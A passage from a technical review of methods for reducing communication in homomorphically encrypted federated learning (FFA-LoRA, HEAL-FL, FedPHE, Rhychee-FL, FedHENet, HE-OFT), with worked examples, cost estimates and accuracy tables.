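FFA-LoRA avoids the problem by giving all clients the same random A and training only B. The average of B₁A and B₂A equals the average of B₁ and B₂, multiplied by A, so the server gets the exact result by adding ciphertexts. Leaving out A halves the upload if the weight matrices are square, and reduces it further in models with smaller value matrices. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, found that B makes up 36 per cent of a TinyLlama-1.1B adapter and 40 per cent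 of a LLaMA-3.2-3B adapter. The complete TinyLlama adapter would fill 550 CKKS ciphertexts, and B alone would fill 198.

Fixing A at random values makes the model slightly worse. In Franklin's unencrypted tests with ten clients and 15 rounds, FFA-LoRA cut traffic by 61.9 per cent but raised the loss on new examples by about 0.025. A compromise was to train both matrices until the training loss improved by less than 1 per cent in a round, and then freeze A. This cut traffic by 40.5 per cent and raised the loss by 0.006. However, the server compresses stacked matrices before A is frozen, so an encrypted version would need another way to combine them.

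Clients with slow connections can also send only some columns of B. *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) shows that this works with masks that cancel in the sum, if each pair of clients uses masks only for the columns they both send. The approach should also work with CKKS. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, one column of B has 4,096 values and fills one ciphertext, so the server can add the columns independently.

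### HEAL-FL's shared basis

Adapters leave most of the model unchanged. Ahmed and colleagues designed HEAL-FL for training from scratch, when every weight has to change. The clients use the same set of directions, called a basis, and send only how far their weights extend in each direction.

For a weight matrix W with m rows and a larger number of columns, n, the basis V has r directions, where r is half of m. A normal round has three steps:

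1. Each client trains W, computes the coefficients C = WV, and encrypts and sends them. C has m × r values instead of m × n.
2. The server adds the encrypted coefficients.
3. The clients decrypt the sum, divide it by the number of clients and multiply the result by the transposed basis, Vᵀ, to get the new weights.

Suppose a row has two weights and the basis has one direction, (0.6, 0.8). The first client's row is (3, 4), so its coefficient is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The second client's row is (4, 3), which gives 4.8. The coefficients average 4.9, so the clients rebuild the row as (2.94, 3.92), while the true average is (3.5, 3.5). Each client sends one number instead of two, but the rebuilt row leaves out the part of the weights outside the shared direction.

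The most useful directions change during training, so the clients update the basis every five rounds. Computing the best basis from encrypted weights would be very expensive. Instead, each client computes

Y = Wᵀ(WV)

and sends it encrypted. This multiplication stretches the directions in which the weights are largest, so the sum of all the Y matrices moves the basis towards them. The clients decrypt the sum and convert it into a new set of perpendicular directions. A single step is enough for Ahmed and colleagues because they start from the previous basis. The server still only adds.

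With HEAL-FL, a client encrypts 82.3 per cent fewer values for the image model ResNet-18 and 83.1 per cent fewer for ResNet-34 over five rounds, including one basis update. This is mostly because of the shape of the layers, many of which use 3 by 3 filters that give a matrix with m rows and 9m columns. Five complete updates of such a matrix have 45m² values. HEAL-FL needs 2.5m² values for the coefficients and 4.5m² for the basis update, a total of 7m², which is 84 per cent fewer.

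### Fewer parameters but more rounds

Ahmed and colleagues compared HEAL-FL with full encryption, using ten clients that upload at 2 MB per second and leaving out download times. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100.

| | ResNet-18, even data | ResNet-18, uneven data | ResNet-34, even data | ResNet-34, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved with CKKS | 31% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
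| Time saved with Paillier | 39% | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| Accuracy, full encryption | 91.6% | 90.2% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy, HEAL-FL | 90.7% | 88.8% | 70.7% | 68.3% |

Total time fell by at most 30.9 per cent with CKKS and 38.6 per cent with Paillier, far less than the number of parameters sent fell. Local training takes as long as before, and HEAL-FL needs more rounds because each round loses some information.

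The Paillier results give a rough idea of how many more rounds are needed. Encryption and data transfer take up nearly all of a Paillier round, so a round with 82.3 per cent fewer values should take about 18 per cent of the original time. Training ResNet-18 still took 61 per cent of the original total time, which implies about 3.5 times as many rounds. For ResNet-34 with uneven data, the same calculation gives five times as many. Total traffic would therefore fall by only 15 to 39 per cent.

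In Ahmed and colleagues' results, HEAL-FL also lowered accuracy in all four cases, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, though they write that it causes no degradation.

The HEAL-FL paper also compares its 83 per cent reduction with that of Pack, which shortens an upload by 63 per cent. The comparison covers a single round, so it leaves out HEAL-FL's extra rounds. Clients could use both methods together, since Pack makes ciphertexts smaller and HEAL-FL reduces their number.

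### Dropping whole packs

Clients that each choose their own largest gradients can't pack them. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPHE*, solve this by packing first. Each client divides its update into packs of 4,096 values, enough to fill one ciphertext. It ranks the packs by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared values), encrypts the highest-ranking ones and drops the rest. It also sends an unencrypted list of the packs it kept, so the server can add matching ones.

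For example, if a pack holds two values, an update might consist of the packs (3, 4), (1, 1) and (0, 2), with norms of 5, 1.4 and 2. A client that keeps two packs sends the first and third, so it sends the zero in the third pack and drops both ones in the second. The unencrypted list also shows the server which parts of the model changed most.

The number of packs a client can drop depends on the task. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, keeping 10 per cent of the packs cut traffic by factors of 8.5 and 10.4, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, dropping half the packs lowered accuracy by 12.6 and 13.1 percentage points. Clients had to keep 70 per cent to limit the loss of accuracy to 1.45 points, which cut traffic by factors of only 1.49 and 1.43.

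On MNIST, accuracy fell by up to 6.65 points when clients kept a random 70 per cent of the packs, but by at most 1.45 points when they ranked the packs by norm.

FedPHE also groups clients with similar updates and lets only the fastest client in each group take part. Together, both measures cut traffic by a factor of 2 to 18 compared with ordinary packed CKKS. On the two CIFAR datasets, FedPHE still needed about six times as much traffic as BatchCrypt, which sends every gradient.

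### Sharing only a small model

Another option is to train a smaller model from the start. *Rhychee-FL*, by Nam, Moitra and colleagues, replaces the neural network with one vector for each class. A fixed random transformation turns every image into a long vector. Training adds the image's vector to the correct class's vector and subtracts it from another class's. For the ten digits in MNIST, ten vectors of 2,000 values make 20,000 parameters, which would fit in five ciphertexts of 4,096 slots each. Accuracy was 96.0 per cent, and a client needed 86 milliseconds to encrypt and decrypt the model.

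A random transformation is not learned from the data, so for harder tasks clients can use a public pretrained network to produce the vectors and share only the layer that comes after it. *FedHENet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single exchange. Every client runs its images through the same frozen ResNet-18 and sends statistics about the results to the server, which uses them to calculate the best output layer directly.

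With ten clients on CIFAR-10, FedHENet's accuracy stayed at about 83.7 per cent however the images were distributed. Federated averaging with the same frozen network reached 85.3 per cent with fairly even data but only 33.3 per cent when each client had images of a single class. FedHENet's one exchange transferred 331 MB in total, not much less than the 358 MB for ten rounds of federated averaging, because the statistics are much larger than the layer.

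Encryption made FedHENet's messages only about 2.25 times as large, probably because the clients leave most of the statistics unencrypted. Dopico-Castro and colleagues consider only the encrypted part sensitive. But the server can use the unencrypted part to work out how the image features vary together. If a client had a single image, the server could recover that image's features, except for their sign and scale.

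### One encrypted exchange in HE-OFT

Kanpak and colleagues encrypt all the training results that clients share. In HE-OFT (October 2026), each client trains a low-rank adapter and a classifier head, the last layer of the model. It keeps the adapter and uploads the change in the head once.

The head has a weight for every feature and one bias for each class. With C classes and d features, it has C × (d + 1) values, however many layers the rest of the model has. Each client uploads two versions of the head, for use with and without its adapter, and one ciphertext with the number of examples it has in each class. With 768 features, that makes

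2 × ⌈769 × C / 16,384⌉ + 1

ciphertexts of 4 MiB each. The upload is 12 MiB for 4 classes and 44 MiB for 100. With 4,096 features and 100 classes, it is 212 MiB. The 409,600 weights fill exactly 25 ciphertexts, and the 100 biases need another one.

The server averages the clients' changes separately for each class, and clients with more examples of that class count for more. If one client changed a weight by 0.2 based on 90 examples and another changed it by 0.6 based on 10, the average is (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.24. The server does the division under encryption, because a group of clients that knew the total number of examples could subtract their own counts to find another client's. With ten clients, this takes 4.2 seconds.

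The table shows accuracy with ten clients whose data covers the classes very unevenly. The first four tasks are text classification. In the "decrypted" column, the clients also combine their adapters and decrypt the whole result.

| Task | Classes | One client alone | HE-OFT | Decrypted | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 47.5% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 92.1% |
| TREC | 6 | 40.0% | 60.7% | 71.1% | 96.7% |
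| DBpedia | 14 | 45.1% | 78.9% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 24.9% | 68.6% | 76.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 19.7% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 89.3% |

HE-OFT is much better than a client working alone, but still 14 to 36 points below training on all the data together. On every task except DBpedia, more than half of that gap remains even if the clients decrypt the combined model. The encrypted arithmetic itself doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

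### Paying for every answer

Nobody decrypts the shared head in HE-OFT, so using the model also requires encrypted computation. To classify a text, a client runs the public part of the model locally and sends the encrypted features to the server. The server multiplies them by the encrypted head and finds the highest class score without decrypting the scores. The clients, who each hold a share of the secret key, then convert the answer so that only the client that asked can read it.

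Comparing encrypted scores takes many consecutive multiplications, so the server has to bootstrap 19 times for 4 classes and 69 times for 100. On one processor core, an answer takes 443 seconds with 4 classes and 1,713 seconds with 100. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that bootstrapping on a graphics processor would reduce this to between 56 and 255 seconds. With ten clients, each query also takes 13.5 MiB of traffic, so four queries use more than one client's training upload for 100 classes.

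HE-OFT shifts encrypted computation from training to use. Kanpak and colleagues compare it with POSEIDON, an earlier system that trains a small image network entirely under encryption. With ten parties, POSEIDON took 5,283 seconds to train and 0.38 seconds to answer a query. HE-OFT needs only seconds of encrypted computation to combine the heads, but answering a thousand queries would take one processor core five days with 4 classes and 20 days with 100.

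Hiding the scores takes most of that time. If the server returned them, as POSEIDON does, a query with 4 classes would take 2.6 seconds, but a client could then calculate the whole head from 769 answers. A client that receives only the class label needs 12,000 to 200,000 queries to build a copy that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time. Clients willing to share the head with each other can avoid these queries altogether by decrypting it once and classifying on their own machines.

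HE-OFT's small upload also leaves out some large one-off costs. Each client sends 344 MiB of key material, and the server needs 8.7 GiB of bootstrapping keys. The clients also have to test under encryption whether the head works better with or without their adapters. With 20 clients and 100 classes, this took two hours and 145 GiB of traffic, about 170 times as much as all 20 clients' training uploads together. (Bootstrapping on the server would reduce the traffic but take longer.)

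The tested system also adds less noise during joint decryption than its security proof requires. Adding enough noise would require a longer modulus, which would raise all of these costs.

### When the whole model has to change

Adapters and classifier heads can be small because the pretrained model has already learned most of what the task requires. Pretraining starts from random weights, and all of them have to change. A rank-8 adapter can represent only a narrow range of changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An adapter of rank 2,048 has as many values as the matrix, and one that can represent every possible change needs rank 4,096 and twice as many values.

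HEAL-FL can train a model from scratch, but it would reduce the data sent by less in a language model than in ResNet-18, because attention matrices are often square. For a square matrix, clients would send coefficients equal to half the number of values in the matrix each round, plus a basis update of the same size every fifth round, for an average of 60 per cent. The feed-forward matrices in the 6.74-billion-parameter Llama 2 are wider, at 4,096 by 11,008, which lowers the average for the whole model to about 40 per cent. In CKKS slots, that is roughly 170 GB per round instead of 431 GB.

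If training then needed more than 2.5 times as many rounds, clients would send more data in total than with full encryption. Ahmed and colleagues tested only image models, and their results imply that these need 3.5 to 5 times as many rounds.
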